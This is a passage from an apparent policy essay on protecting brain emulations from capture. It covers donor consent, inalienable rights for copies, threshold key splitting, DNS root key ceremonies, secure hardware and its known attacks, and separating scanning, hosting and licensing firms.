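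Some people will agree to be scanned because they need the money. The payment would go to their families, since scanning kills the donor or follows soon after death. A project could easily afford to pay $1 million, which would cover about 25 hours of hosting at current estimates. People who are already dying would face a different pressure, because they might see a free scan as their only chance to go on in some form. Sandberg compares scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Courts can cancel a contract signed under duress, but the donor would already be dead, and the family could recover only the money or the disks.

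In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy consider who should be uploaded first. They want volunteers from all over the world to give informed consent, although they concede that nobody could tell the volunteers all the risks. They suggest a long training period, modelled on the one for early American astronauts, to give them time to change their minds. This would help someone who was frightened or confused, but it would do less for someone who was poor, because they would still be poor when the training ended.

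Feygin and colleagues would also bar everyone who works on the project, and their relatives, from donating their brains for scanning. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule for its laboratory staff, partly because they might feel pressured to volunteer. The bar would also guard against capture, since copies of an executive who became the project's first template could end up in every important post. While scanning is fatal, this is less tempting to a healthy executive, who would have to die for it. An old or sick one might not mind, but the proposed upper age limit of 65 would exclude many of them. However, the project's managers would enforce the bar, and a faction among them could ignore it or put forward an admirer who had never worked there.

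A further difficulty is that their ideal donor might also appeal to a captor. They would like someone passive and averse to conflict, but also honest, independent and uninterested in power. A safety committee might well prefer that person. A captor would worry about the independence, but could test for it and choose a less independent candidate.

### A right that the copy cannot sign away

The best reply to the one-donor objection is to give the right to the copy and make that right inalienable. The donor's consent then permits only the scan. Every copy run afterwards can refuse work and forbid further copying or editing, whatever contracts the donor or an earlier copy signed. Whoever runs a copy must respect these rights, however they obtained the file, just as someone who bought a slave in good faith has no claim on him once slavery is illegal. The California court declined to impose this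 kind of liability on later holders of Moore's cells.

If a copy's consent had no legal effect, its host would gain nothing by restarting it until it said yes. The case for such a rule is even clearer when the host can edit the copy, because the host could then make it agree to anything.

However, the right works only for copies that want to use it. A captor who chooses a fanatic as his template expects the copies to be content and therefore not to sue. To stop him, the law would have to forbid some uses even when every copy agrees, such as staffing an army from one template, and someone other than the copies would have to enforce the ban. Calabresi and Melamed observed that a rule against giving up an entitlement can also limit the entitlement itself. Such a ban leaves the copy little choice, and the protection comes from public regulation of what hosts may do.

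An unwilling copy might not reach a court, because its host controls everything it sees and can pause, reset or delete it before it complains. Slowing it down could be enough, since a copy running at a thousandth of normal speed would take over a year to live through nine hours. Gizmodo has raised the question of whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time. Habeas corpus could help in some cases because it lets outsiders act for a prisoner who cannot act for himself, but they would first have to learn that the copy existed and then convince a judge that it was a person. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to order the release of an elephant from the Bronx Zoo under habeas corpus. Unlike the elephant, an emulation could speak for itself, but only if its host allowed it to.

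Chomanski, a philosopher who has written on the vulnerability of emulated minds, treats protecting them as a problem of institutional design and prefers several competing institutions to a single central authority. Legal personhood alone would leave a copy dependent on its host. A right to leave is of little use to a copy that has nowhere else to run. One company could still refuse to license the modelling software to a rival host, because neither the copy nor its donor would have any claim on that software.

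The right would be easier to enforce while emulations need a lot of hardware. A copy that needs 20,000 fast chips can run in only a few countries, so a handful of governments could make the right effective almost everywhere by recognising it. Once emulations were compressed to run on fewer chips, a host could send the files to any country that treated emulations as software, and the copies there could not enforce the right in court.

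## Splitting the keys to scans and computers among several parties

A court can protect a copy only where it has power over the host. Encryption works in any country, because a host that has the file but not the key cannot run the emulation. If several people in different places each hold part of the key, a captor has to win over enough of them. Engineers developed these methods for company signatures, internet security, nuclear weapons and AI chips. Apart from a few hobbyists' sketches, they have been applied to emulations only by analogy.

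### Dividing a key

Encrypting a file at rest means storing it scrambled, so that only somebody with the key can read it. A template may fill a few petabytes, but its key can be a 32-byte number, which no existing computer could find by trying every possibility. At the imagined institute, two administrators with passwords could steal 500 people's scans. If the scans were encrypted, the administrators would also have to get the key to read them.

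A key kept in a single safe is lost if the safe burns, and every spare copy is one more that a thief could steal. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way around this problem. It starts with eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys each. In Shamir's threshold scheme, also called a k-of-n scheme, each of n people holds one number instead. Any k of them can work out the key together, while k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

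A small example shows how a 2-of-3 scheme works. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line 7 + 5x. The three holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 0 (the remainder of 17) and 5 (the remainder of 22). Any two holders can recover the key because two points determine a line. For example, between the first and third holders' points, the value changes by 5 − 12 = −7 over two steps. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, and subtracting 5 from the first holder's 12 gives the key, 7.

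The first holder can't learn anything about the key from the 12 alone. A key of 0 would fit it with a slope of 12, a key of 1 with a slope of 11, and so on through all 17 possible keys, each equally likely. Real schemes use much larger primes and, for thresholds above two, curves instead of lines.

Shamir added that a company could give its president three shares and a vice-president two, so that in a 3-of-n scheme the president could sign alone. Anyone assessing a scheme for emulations would therefore need to know how many shares each party holds, because the smallest capturing coalition might be one party even when the advertised threshold is higher.

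### Choosing k and n

In a 5-of-9 scheme, any five holders can steal the key, and any five can block its use because the remaining four are too few to use it. Suppose each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corruptible and a separate 10 per cent chance of refusing to help or losing their share.

| Shares needed, out of 9 | Holders needed to block | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
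|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61% | one in a billion |
| 3 | 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 1 | one in a billion | 61% |

With a single holder, both chances would be 10 per cent. The arrangement in the middle row is about a hundred times safer by both measures, which is why Shamir favoured setting n at 2k − 1.

The theft figure depends heavily on the holders being independent. If five of the nine answer to one government, and that government has a 10 per cent chance of turning on the project, the chance of theft is back to 10 per cent. Even four holders under one government raise it to about 4 per cent, because the government then needs only one more. Copies of the same person would be the extreme case, because they start with the same loyalties, and a captor who persuades one can try the same argument on the rest.

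A scheme also weakens over time. A scan might stay in storage for 40 years, and if each holder had a 10 per cent chance of leaking their share each year, a thief would almost certainly collect five. Shamir proposed regularly issuing new shares by drawing a new curve that gives the same key. Old and new shares don't combine, so a thief needs five from the same issue. With yearly renewal, the chance of theft over 40 years falls to about 3.5 per cent, provided that the theft needs five leaks within one year and honest holders destroy their old shares.

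### Signing without assembling the key

Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine takes three executives' cards, rebuilds the secret key, signs and then destroys the key. Somebody who tampers with the machine can make it keep the key. Threshold signing removes this risk because nobody ever assembles the key.

In the small example, the first and third holders multiply their shares by fixed weights, 10 and 8, which depend only on who is taking part. The first gets 120, which is 1 modulo 17, and the third gets 40, which is 6. Adding 1 and 6 gives the key, 7. In some signature schemes, signing means raising a number computed from the message to the power of the key. The first holder can raise it to the power 1 and the third to the power 6. Multiplying the two results gives the seventh power, the finished signature, and neither holder has shown the other a share. With numbers this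 small, anyone could work out the powers from the results, but real ones run to dozens of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to do it.

An emulation project could require signatures from five of nine key holders on every order to start a copy. The order would name the template, the host, the purpose and how long the copy may run. But this restrains only machines that check signatures, and a host with a readable template could run copies on other machines. The project can also require five of the holders to take part in decrypting a template, though decryption still leaves a readable template on somebody's computer.

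The scanning laboratory also has a readable copy of the brain scan while it traces the wiring, so if it secretly keeps its working files, it doesn't need the key holders. Similarly, the engineers who write the modelling software can always read it.

### The internet's master key

The best-documented threshold scheme in daily use protects the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. A master key authenticates the top level of that directory, so computers can check whether the entries are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA arm and keeps it in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that sign with a key without revealing it.

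IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a module and five of seven share holders to restore the key that protects the backups. The share holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares. The officers and share holders all come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the directory's top level. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), the officers needed for a signing meet every three months at one of two sites in the United States.

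The officers have less control than these numbers suggest. Their smart cards stay in deposit boxes inside the operator's safe, and each officer takes home only a metal key to one box (RIPE NCC, 2020). The published policy includes the cards' PIN, 11223344. If the officers can't attend before the current signatures expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff film themselves drilling the boxes open and signing without them. Staff had already drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned, according to IANA's slides about the pandemic (2020).

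In April 2020, few of the officers could travel. ICANN considered drilling open three boxes, but The Register (2020) reported that trouble with a jammed safe in February had made this unattractive. RIPE Labs (2020) recounted that four officers instead transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who stood in for them. The staff generated enough signatures for nine months instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) includes the broadcast and the audit footage.

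The operator's own staff can therefore use the key without any outsider. The main safeguard is that people would probably notice, since the staff would have to open a guarded room and two safes and explain missing footage. That is reasonable for a key whose misuse would cause trouble on a public network, but much too weak for a template, which a thief could duplicate in private. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government proposal archived in 2008, would have given several operators a fragment each of the master key. A scan custodian would do better to copy this design, because no single organisation would have the whole key in its own building.

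The internet can also replace its key. It switched to a new one on 11 October 2026, and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old one. Computers can keep trusting the old key until then, but afterwards a stolen copy should be useless. Changing the key to a template doesn't stop a thief who has already decrypted the template from using it.

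### Locks on nuclear weapons

Control of American nuclear weapons is split among smaller groups. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and both people must know the procedure well enough to notice the other doing something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in another centre must do the same, so a launch takes four people. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming them until higher command releases the code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops might have seized the weapons.

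Commanders who worry about being unable to fire have a reason to weaken such locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had kept the Minuteman code at eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denied. Britain's missile submarines have no coded lock, so their crews could still fire if an attack destroyed the government. The owner of an emulation project might argue in the same way for a spare key in the director's office.

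These rules protect against a thief or a rogue crew, but they do not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. Similarly, two-person rules on an emulation project's vaults would keep it fairly safe from its technicians, but not from whoever appoints and commands them.

### Running a copy means decrypting it

An ordinary chip cannot calculate with encrypted data, so the host's machines have to hold a copy in readable form when it starts. Somebody with access to those machines could pause the copy and read it out.

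Secure hardware, which cloud companies sell as confidential computing, keeps readable data inside the chip or in memory that only the chip can decrypt. Remote attestation lets outsiders check such a chip before they trust it with a key:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and vouches for it with a certificate.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
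3. A key holder elsewhere sends a random number, which stops the host from reusing an old report, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint.
4. If the signature is valid and the software is on the approved list, the key holders send their shares in a form that only this chip can read.

The chip then rebuilds the template's key inside itself. A regulator could use the same reports to help count copies.

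Emulations would need this protection across thousands of chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a version that covers a rack of 72 chips. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 H100-class chips, a copy would still span many racks, and the racks would have to authenticate one another.

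A host also has years of physical access to the machines. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a server's processor and its memory. With it they extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors. Anyone with an attestation key can forge a report that a machine is running approved software, and the parties holding shares of the split keys would then send those shares to the attacker. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections.

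### Computing on encrypted or split data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the host's chips, because it lets a computer work on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. The mailing-list post *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes giving someone an encrypted brain state to run for a simulated year, with only the owner able to read the result. The host could start a thousand such copies but would gain neither their labour nor their secrets, because it could not read anything they wrote. The post also raises the question of whether the person would be conscious before anyone decrypted the result, and the forum essay *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* builds a longer philosophical argument on the same possibility.

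Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) is one of the few pieces specifically about securing emulations. Its author, who admits to having only a modest computing education, wanted to stop people from running simulated hells. A reader who had built an encrypted image-recognition network for the US Department of Defense replied that this kind of encryption either restricts the mathematics or takes "a million years". The step where an artificial neuron decides how strongly to respond is especially difficult, and a brain model has many such steps.

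Estimates of the slowdown from computing on encrypted data usually run from ten thousand to a million times, though designers of specialised chips hope to reduce it. At ten thousand times, a copy on its usual computers would take about fourteen months to live through one hour, at a cost of $400 million. The slowdown for a brain would probably be worse, because a computer that can't read the data can't tell which neurons are silent, and so loses the 10- to 50-fold saving from skipping their synapses. Compression would help, although it makes most other controls harder. If a compressed copy cost $30 an hour to run unencrypted, each hour it lived through would cost about $300,000 at the same slowdown.

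Several computers can also each hold a share of every number and calculate on the shares, which is called secure multi-party computation. Each computer can add shares alone, but multiplying or comparing numbers generally requires the computers to exchange messages. PUMA, a three-computer system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a seven-billion-parameter language model, compared with a fraction of a second on an ordinary AI chip.

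Distance between the computers running a brain model adds a delay that faster chips cannot remove. The reference model updates synapses 10,000 times a second. If the computers are 1,000 kilometres apart, a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to go there and back. If they have to exchange data once per update, simulating one second would take at least 100 seconds. Putting all the computers in one building would fix the delay but would leave them under one landlord and one government.

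Both methods could still be useful for small tasks that don't require running the whole emulation, such as checking that two custodians hold the same file. Copies that have to work or talk at human speed will need secure hardware for the foreseeable future.

### Chips that obey several parties

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, for AI chips. A sealed enclosure would hold the chip and a second processor, and all data going in or out would have to pass through that processor. Opening the enclosure would wipe its secret keys and could destroy the chip. The second processor could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the devices as conceptual.

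An emulation's files would open only inside such chips, which would enforce the threshold scheme by refusing to start a copy without enough signatures. This would make hardware faults more serious. If each sealed unit held one chip and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false tamper alarm each year, a copy running on 20,000 chips would lose part of its memory about twice a year. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists reliability among its requirements, but for AI a failed chip usually means repeating some work. An emulation's host would have to save the copy often, and every saved state would need the same protection as the template.

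The rules must also be hard to amend. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows an update to change the conditions for accepting later updates. Five of nine approvers could then pass a revision that lets any two of them decide everything afterwards. Fixing the threshold permanently in the chip would prevent this, but nobody could then correct a badly chosen threshold. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that rules limiting future rules are technically difficult.

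### Deadlock and lost keys

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, all the approvers, probably major states, must sign each new set of rules. Each set expires after perhaps three months so that nobody can keep using an old one. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, every chip locks. A locked data centre costs an AI company money, but if the chips were running copies, the deadlock would stop every copy at once.

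Aarne and Petrie describe how an approving state could secretly break the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign, disabling everyone else's. They propose letting some of the approvers extend the current rules. But if one signature is enough, a state could vote for stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. To prevent this, they suggest requiring a larger share of approvers to sign, or making each approver's signing device number its signatures so that it can't issue two for the same period.

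They also consider a fallback that would let chips with expired rules do a limited range of work. For emulations, a sensible fallback would let existing copies continue but bar anyone from starting new ones. Refusing to sign would then stop a project from growing without endangering emulations already running. But the chips would have to distinguish a continuing copy from a restarted one, or a host could use the fallback to replace its copies indefinitely.

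Lost shares are harder to fix. If every module holding the internet's master key failed and too few share holders could be found, IANA would generate another key and publish it. A template cannot be replaced that way because the brain it was scanned from no longer exists. If five of nine holders died or lost their shares before anyone issued new ones, no one could ever decrypt the file. A copy already running might be saved under a new key, but it would have changed since it started.

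A yearly check like IANA's is essential, and holders should pass on their shares when they retire. Refusing to use a share is less serious than losing it, because a holder who refuses can change their mind. This favours a threshold slightly above half for starting copies, with frequent checks to offset the greater risk of losing the file.

### Orders from a government

A government can order people to give up their key shares. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand the key to encrypted material, and the notice can forbid the recipient to tell anyone. People who don't comply can be imprisoned. If the institute's nine holders all lived in Britain, the state could collect five shares this way without the public hearing about it.

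The obvious defence is to spread the holders across countries so that no state can command five of them, and preferably no more than two or three. Aliases and secret addresses might help a little. But states have allies, holders travel, and a foreign holder with family in the country is easier to threaten. The holders' nationality also matters less if the protected object is in one place. The internet's officers come from outside the operator, but both sites are in the United States, where a court could order the staff to open the boxes.

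Some of this pressure can be useful. A court with good reason to inspect a template, such as a complaint that its copies are being tortured, would also need five shares, and a scheme that resists every government would resist that court. The holders would have to decide which orders to cooperate with, so they need a written mandate and money for lawyers.

### The chip maker holds a key too

Remote attestation works only if outsiders can trust the chip manufacturer's certificate. A manufacturer that certifies a fake chip, or keeps copies of the secret keys it installs, can persuade the key holders to send their shares to a machine whose contents it can read. The manufacturer may then be able to capture a 5-of-9 scheme alone, even though it is not one of the nine key holders.

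A government can also put pressure on that company. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple to help. A different manufacturer could comply without a challenge. Depending on a manufacturer can also cause problems even when no one acts in bad faith. ICANN had to create the new master key because it was moving to new security modules, and a custodian in that position would have to move the keys for every template.

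Aarne and Petrie also worry about backdoors, and mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They recommend open designs that experts from rival states have reviewed together. Inspectors would also watch production and test perhaps one finished chip in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. An attacker who needed 20,000 altered chips to run an uncompressed copy would almost certainly be exposed, if the tests could recognise an altered chip. If a compressed copy needed only 15, the chance that the sample included one would be 1.5 per cent. Stealing a file might take only one altered chip, if the other chips trusted it enough to send it the rest of the file.

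Aarne and Petrie's strongest suggestion is for rival blocs to build separate processors to the same specification. Each device would contain both processors and lock if they disagreed. Each bloc could also design one layer of the enclosure. A backdoor in one processor would then be much less useful unless the other had it too, so the smallest coalition of manufacturers able to compromise a device would rise from one to two. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to raise the security overhead from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which is small compared with the cost of running a copy. Countries outside both blocs would still have to trust the blocs not to collude.

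Even with such chips, the key holders could not start a copy if only one firm had working modelling software and it refused to license that software. They could stop the firm from using their templates, but the firm might own a scanning laboratory and collect its own.

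## Keeping scanning, hosting and licensing in separate hands

A government could bar the firm that owns the modelling software from also owning a scanning laboratory. This would be a form of structural separation, a rule that firms at one stage of an industry may not own or control firms at another. Legislators and courts have applied such rules to railways, banks, telephones and electricity, but the precedents apply to emulations only by analogy.

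An emulation industry would probably contain three kinds of business. A scanning company recruits donors, preserves and images their brains, and traces the wiring. A licensing company turns scans into templates and sells employers the right to use copies. It resembles a staffing agency, except that it can send out the same worker many times at once. A hosting company runs the copies and charges for chips and electricity. The modelling software could belong to any of the three or to a fourth firm.

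### What one owner could do

A company that owned scanning, hosting and licensing could leave an independent laboratory with no way to use its scans. If the company agreed to host a rival's templates, it would see which ones employers used most and could recruit similar donors.

A single firm that scanned, hosted and licensed emulations could easily hide copies. When separate companies do this work, every copy leaves a record, because the host bills the licensing company, which bills the employer. Inside one firm, a copy needs no contract or invoice, and managers decide what records to keep. The same managers would write the donor's consent form, the employer's licence and the data centre's rules. A copy that objected to its hours could complain only to the firm's staff and would have no other host to move to.

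*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) argues that laws ordering a firm to treat everyone fairly work badly on their own. It discusses companies such as Amazon, which runs a marketplace and sells its own goods there. A fairness rule leaves such a company with the same motive to cheat, and somebody has to prove each case. In 2011 Bloomberg complained that the cable operator Comcast was grouping Bloomberg's news channel unfavourably, despite a promise Comcast had made when it bought NBC, and the regulator took more than two years to decide. In that time a host could run, put to work and delete a great many copies of an emulation. Checking whether one company owns both businesses is usually much easier than proving unfair treatment.

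Khan's best-known precedent is AT&T, which in the 1970s sold local and long-distance calls and made telephones. The US government sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T refused to connect competitors properly and gave them inferior maintenance. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which then had to offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price". A judge supervised the arrangement for twelve years. Khan's argument closest to the worry about capture is a political one that she traces through American banking law, which kept banks out of commerce partly to stop the people who controlled credit from controlling goods as well.

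### Counting the parties

In a country with one scanning laboratory, one licensing company that holds 500 templates, and one host, a single person could capture the whole system if one firm owned all three and its chief executive controlled the board. Separate ownership would raise the number of people needed, but by less than it first appears.

| What the captor wants | One integrated firm | Three separate firms | Three separate firms, once templates fit on a few servers |
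|---|---|---|---|
| To scan a new person and run copies | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| To run extra copies of a stored template | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The laboratory has already scanned the 500 donors, so a captor who needs no others has to control only the hosting and licensing firms. After compression, the licensing company could buy its own servers and do without the host. These counts also assume that the laboratory deletes its working files and that the host never sees a readable template. If either firm keeps a readable copy, a captor needs to control even fewer firms.

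Suppose that each chief executive independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the templates. The chance of misuse is 10 per cent with one integrated firm and 1 per cent when the captor needs both the licensing company and the host. With five licensing companies and five hosts to approach, the captor has about a 17 per cent chance of finding at least one willing firm of each kind, which is higher than with the integrated firm. But those two firms would control only their own templates and computers. The captor would need all the firms at both stages to decide alone who runs anywhere in the country. Competition therefore makes a rogue operation easier and a complete takeover much harder.

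Separate firms also have a financial reason to watch each other. A licensing company loses a fee for every unlicensed copy that a host runs, so it will want to inspect the host's records.

### What separation did in telecoms and electricity

When the British regulator Ofcom considered what to do about BT in 2016, it listed eight models of separation, which TIM's *International Benchmark* summarises. The mildest requires separate accounts. Functional separation puts the network in its own division, sometimes with its own board. Legal separation makes the network a distinct company under the same owner, and ownership separation gives it a different owner.

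Ofcom accepted legal separation for Openreach, which runs BT's local network. Since 2018 Openreach has had its own board, staff and strategy and a duty to treat all customers equally, but BT still owns it. Ofcom's *Monitoring Openreach's independence* (2024) reported that full-fibre broadband had spread from 6 per cent to more than 60 per cent of the country since the change. By 2025 it reached about three-quarters of homes, and Ofcom judged that the arrangement was still working well, according to Mann's *Ofcom: Openreach independence broadly working well* (2025). Ofcom also introduced other rules to encourage investment, so the growth can't all be attributed to separation. An earlier report, Ofcom's *Openreach Monitoring Unit Annual Monitoring Report*, recorded rivals' worries that BT still influenced Openreach's prices.

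New Zealand first tried functional separation, which kept Telecom New Zealand's network and retail units apart within one company. According to TIM, Telecom had to overhaul its computer systems just so that its retail staff could not see the network units' agreements. In December 2011 it split off the network as a separate listed company, Chorus. *Chorus carve out stokes competition diminishes need for regulation* (NBR) reports that the split freed Telecom from the separation rules and let Chorus compete for a government fibre subsidy. The regulator told parliament that neither company now had an economic incentive to push out rivals (McBeth, *NZ regulator happy with outcome of Telecom split*). But Chorus still owned the lines, and regulation turned to protecting the retailers who relied on its fibre (Feasey, 2025, *Telecommunication Regulation in NZ*). A country with only one emulation host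 would similarly need rules on its prices and access even if the host owned no templates.

The record in electricity is more discouraging. In 1998 New Zealand made local power networks give up their retail businesses. Nillesen and Pollitt (2019), in *Ownership Unbundling of Electricity Distribution Networks*, found that the new retailers all merged with generators, and the three largest retailers' share of the market rose from 37 to 70 per cent. The networks' costs per unit fell by about a quarter, but customers saw little of the saving because the networks' margins rose. Separation had a one-off cost of about €130 per customer. In the Netherlands, which separated its networks from 2009, the one-off cost was about €70 per customer, plus about €2 a year because the smaller companies had worse credit ratings. Neither competition nor reliability changed significantly there.

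The Danish energy association Dansk Energi funded that study while Denmark was considering the same policy, so its findings call for some caution. Nillesen and Pollitt also accept that separating the long-distance transmission grid is generally worthwhile, so their criticism applies to local networks. However, Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt (2017), in *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector*, estimated that combining generation and transmission saves a median-sized European utility 14 per cent of its costs. Heim, Krieger and Liebensteiner found that legal separation, a milder measure, cut electricity network charges by 5 to 9 per cent.

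These studies measured prices, competition and power cuts. None tested whether separation kept anyone from seizing an industry, which would be the main reason to apply it to emulations. If separation added 14 per cent to a running cost of $40,000 an hour, each copy would cost roughly $6,000 more an hour. A government might reasonably pay that to guard against such a seizure.

### Two firms, two margins

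Part of the cost of separation comes from double marginalisation, in which each stage adds its own profit margin. Oxera's *Vertical separation* (2009) lists avoiding it among the benefits of integration, along with lower transaction costs and better coordination.

Suppose compressed copies cost $40 an hour to run. Employers would buy 80,000 copy-hours a day at $120 an hour, and 1,000 fewer for each dollar added to the price. An integrated monopolist earns most by charging $120, for a daily profit of $6.4 million. If it is split into a host and a licensing company, each a monopolist, the host earns most by charging the licensing company $120. The licensing company adds $40 and charges employers $160. Employers then buy only 40,000 copy-hours a day and the two firms together earn $4.8 million, so the split leaves both the firms and the employers worse off.

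Competition at either stage would shrink the extra margin, because a host that charged too much would lose customers. Selling half as much would plainly be a waste in most industries, but here it means that half as many copies run, and a regulator worried about an army of copies might not mind.

### Terms for a template licence

Even after separation, the licensing company could favour one employer, so a law could also set terms for every licence. Khan found that most of the separation regimes she studied came with a duty to serve everyone on equal terms. No brain emulation licence exists yet, so the terms below are adapted from ordinary competition law.

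A ban on exclusive templates would stop an employer from buying sole use of the best emulated surgeon or codebreaker. Compulsory licensing would also make the licensing company offer each template to any qualified employer at a published price. It would have to bind only the company and leave each copy free to refuse the job, because otherwise it would impose forced labour on the copies.

Spreading templates among many employers gives thieves more places to steal them from, so employers should work with copies on an approved host and never receive the template files.

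A cap on copies per licensee would limit how large a workforce of copies any one employer could build up. If there were only enough computing power to run 20 copies, a cap of four would spread them over at least five employers. The cap would have to treat companies under common control as one, or a captor could get around it by setting up subsidiaries. A second cap, on copies of any one template, would make it harder to assemble a large force of copies of the same person. Neither cap helps much against a captor who needs only a few copies.

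A licence could also lapse whenever its holder is acquired. The acquirer would then have to apply for a new one, which the regulator could refuse. The law should let copies already at work continue under a temporary licence until the regulator decides.

### Hosts as a regulator's point of contact

Someone has to check that the emulations being run comply with their licences. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments regulate advanced AI partly through the companies that supply its computing power, as they already use banks to combat money laundering. It gives these companies four jobs: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. A company hosting emulations could similarly check who the licensing company and the employer are, record each copy's licence and refuse to start a copy without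 one.

Hosts could do this without inspecting the emulation itself. Heim and colleagues point out that hosts already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware. That is probably enough to work out what type of job is running and how much computing it has consumed. Hosts can't currently verify finer details without access to the customer's code and data. An emulation might stand out because it keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady pace for months, though nobody has tested that. To learn whose mind was being emulated, the host would have to rely on a signed order from the licensing company.

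Large AI companies often run their own data centres, so Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Separate ownership would help because it replaces an internal transfer with a contract that an inspector can read.

Enforcement would have to work differently, because cutting off an emulation company would also stop its copies. The host should save them and transfer them within a fixed time to another host, either a private company or a public computing centre. Compression would make hosts harder to supervise, because there would be many more of them.

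Rules on hosts can disappear quickly if they rest on an executive decision. Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 as their American case study, under which the government had begun to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### How firms get round it

American railways evaded separation a century ago. To get them out of coal mining, the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred them from carrying most goods they owned. One railway responded by dealing with a coal company that shared its directors and office building, under a contract that effectively stopped the coal company from working with anyone else. In another case, a single holding company owned both the railway and the coal company. The Supreme Court eventually ruled against both arrangements, reasoning that control mattered more than legal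 form. Railways still dominated coal, partly because J.P. Morgan and other large banks held interests in both railways and coal companies.

Separation can also shift power to someone else. After a 1989 inquiry, British brewers had to sell 14,000 pubs. The inquiry had promised lower prices, but *Beer and the Tie* (Slade 1998) reports that retail prices rose. Large pub-owning companies have since used leases that require tenants to buy beer through them at a marked-up price. A licensing company could gain similar control over a laboratory by paying for its microscopes in return for every scan it makes over the next twenty years.

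The AI industry already has many ties of this kind. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts that Britain's competition authority described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The French authority was concerned that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was also investing in the cloud companies that buy them. If one investor held a fifth each of the laboratory, the licensing company and the host, it might never need to give them an order, because their boards would know they needed more of its money.

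A common supplier can have similar influence without owning any shares. US investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Five competing emulation hosts that all depended on one chip maker would be less independent than they looked, as would five licensing companies that all used one firm's modelling software.

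Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face shows how a merger can put two stages under one owner. Hugging Face runs the best-known site for sharing AI models, the nearest thing in AI to a library of templates. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has since asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips and clouds. The inquiry may lead to no action, and the broader investigation of Nvidia has already continued from one presidency into the next.

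The department has also looked at SchedMD, which Nvidia bought in December 2025 and whose software helps run supercomputers. An emulation host would need similar software to decide which copies run and when. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says that Nvidia bought the chip start-up Groq for $20 billion, but Mint describes the same transaction as an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. A law that covered only share purchases might not apply to a licensing and hiring agreement, although the start-up would lose its independence either way.

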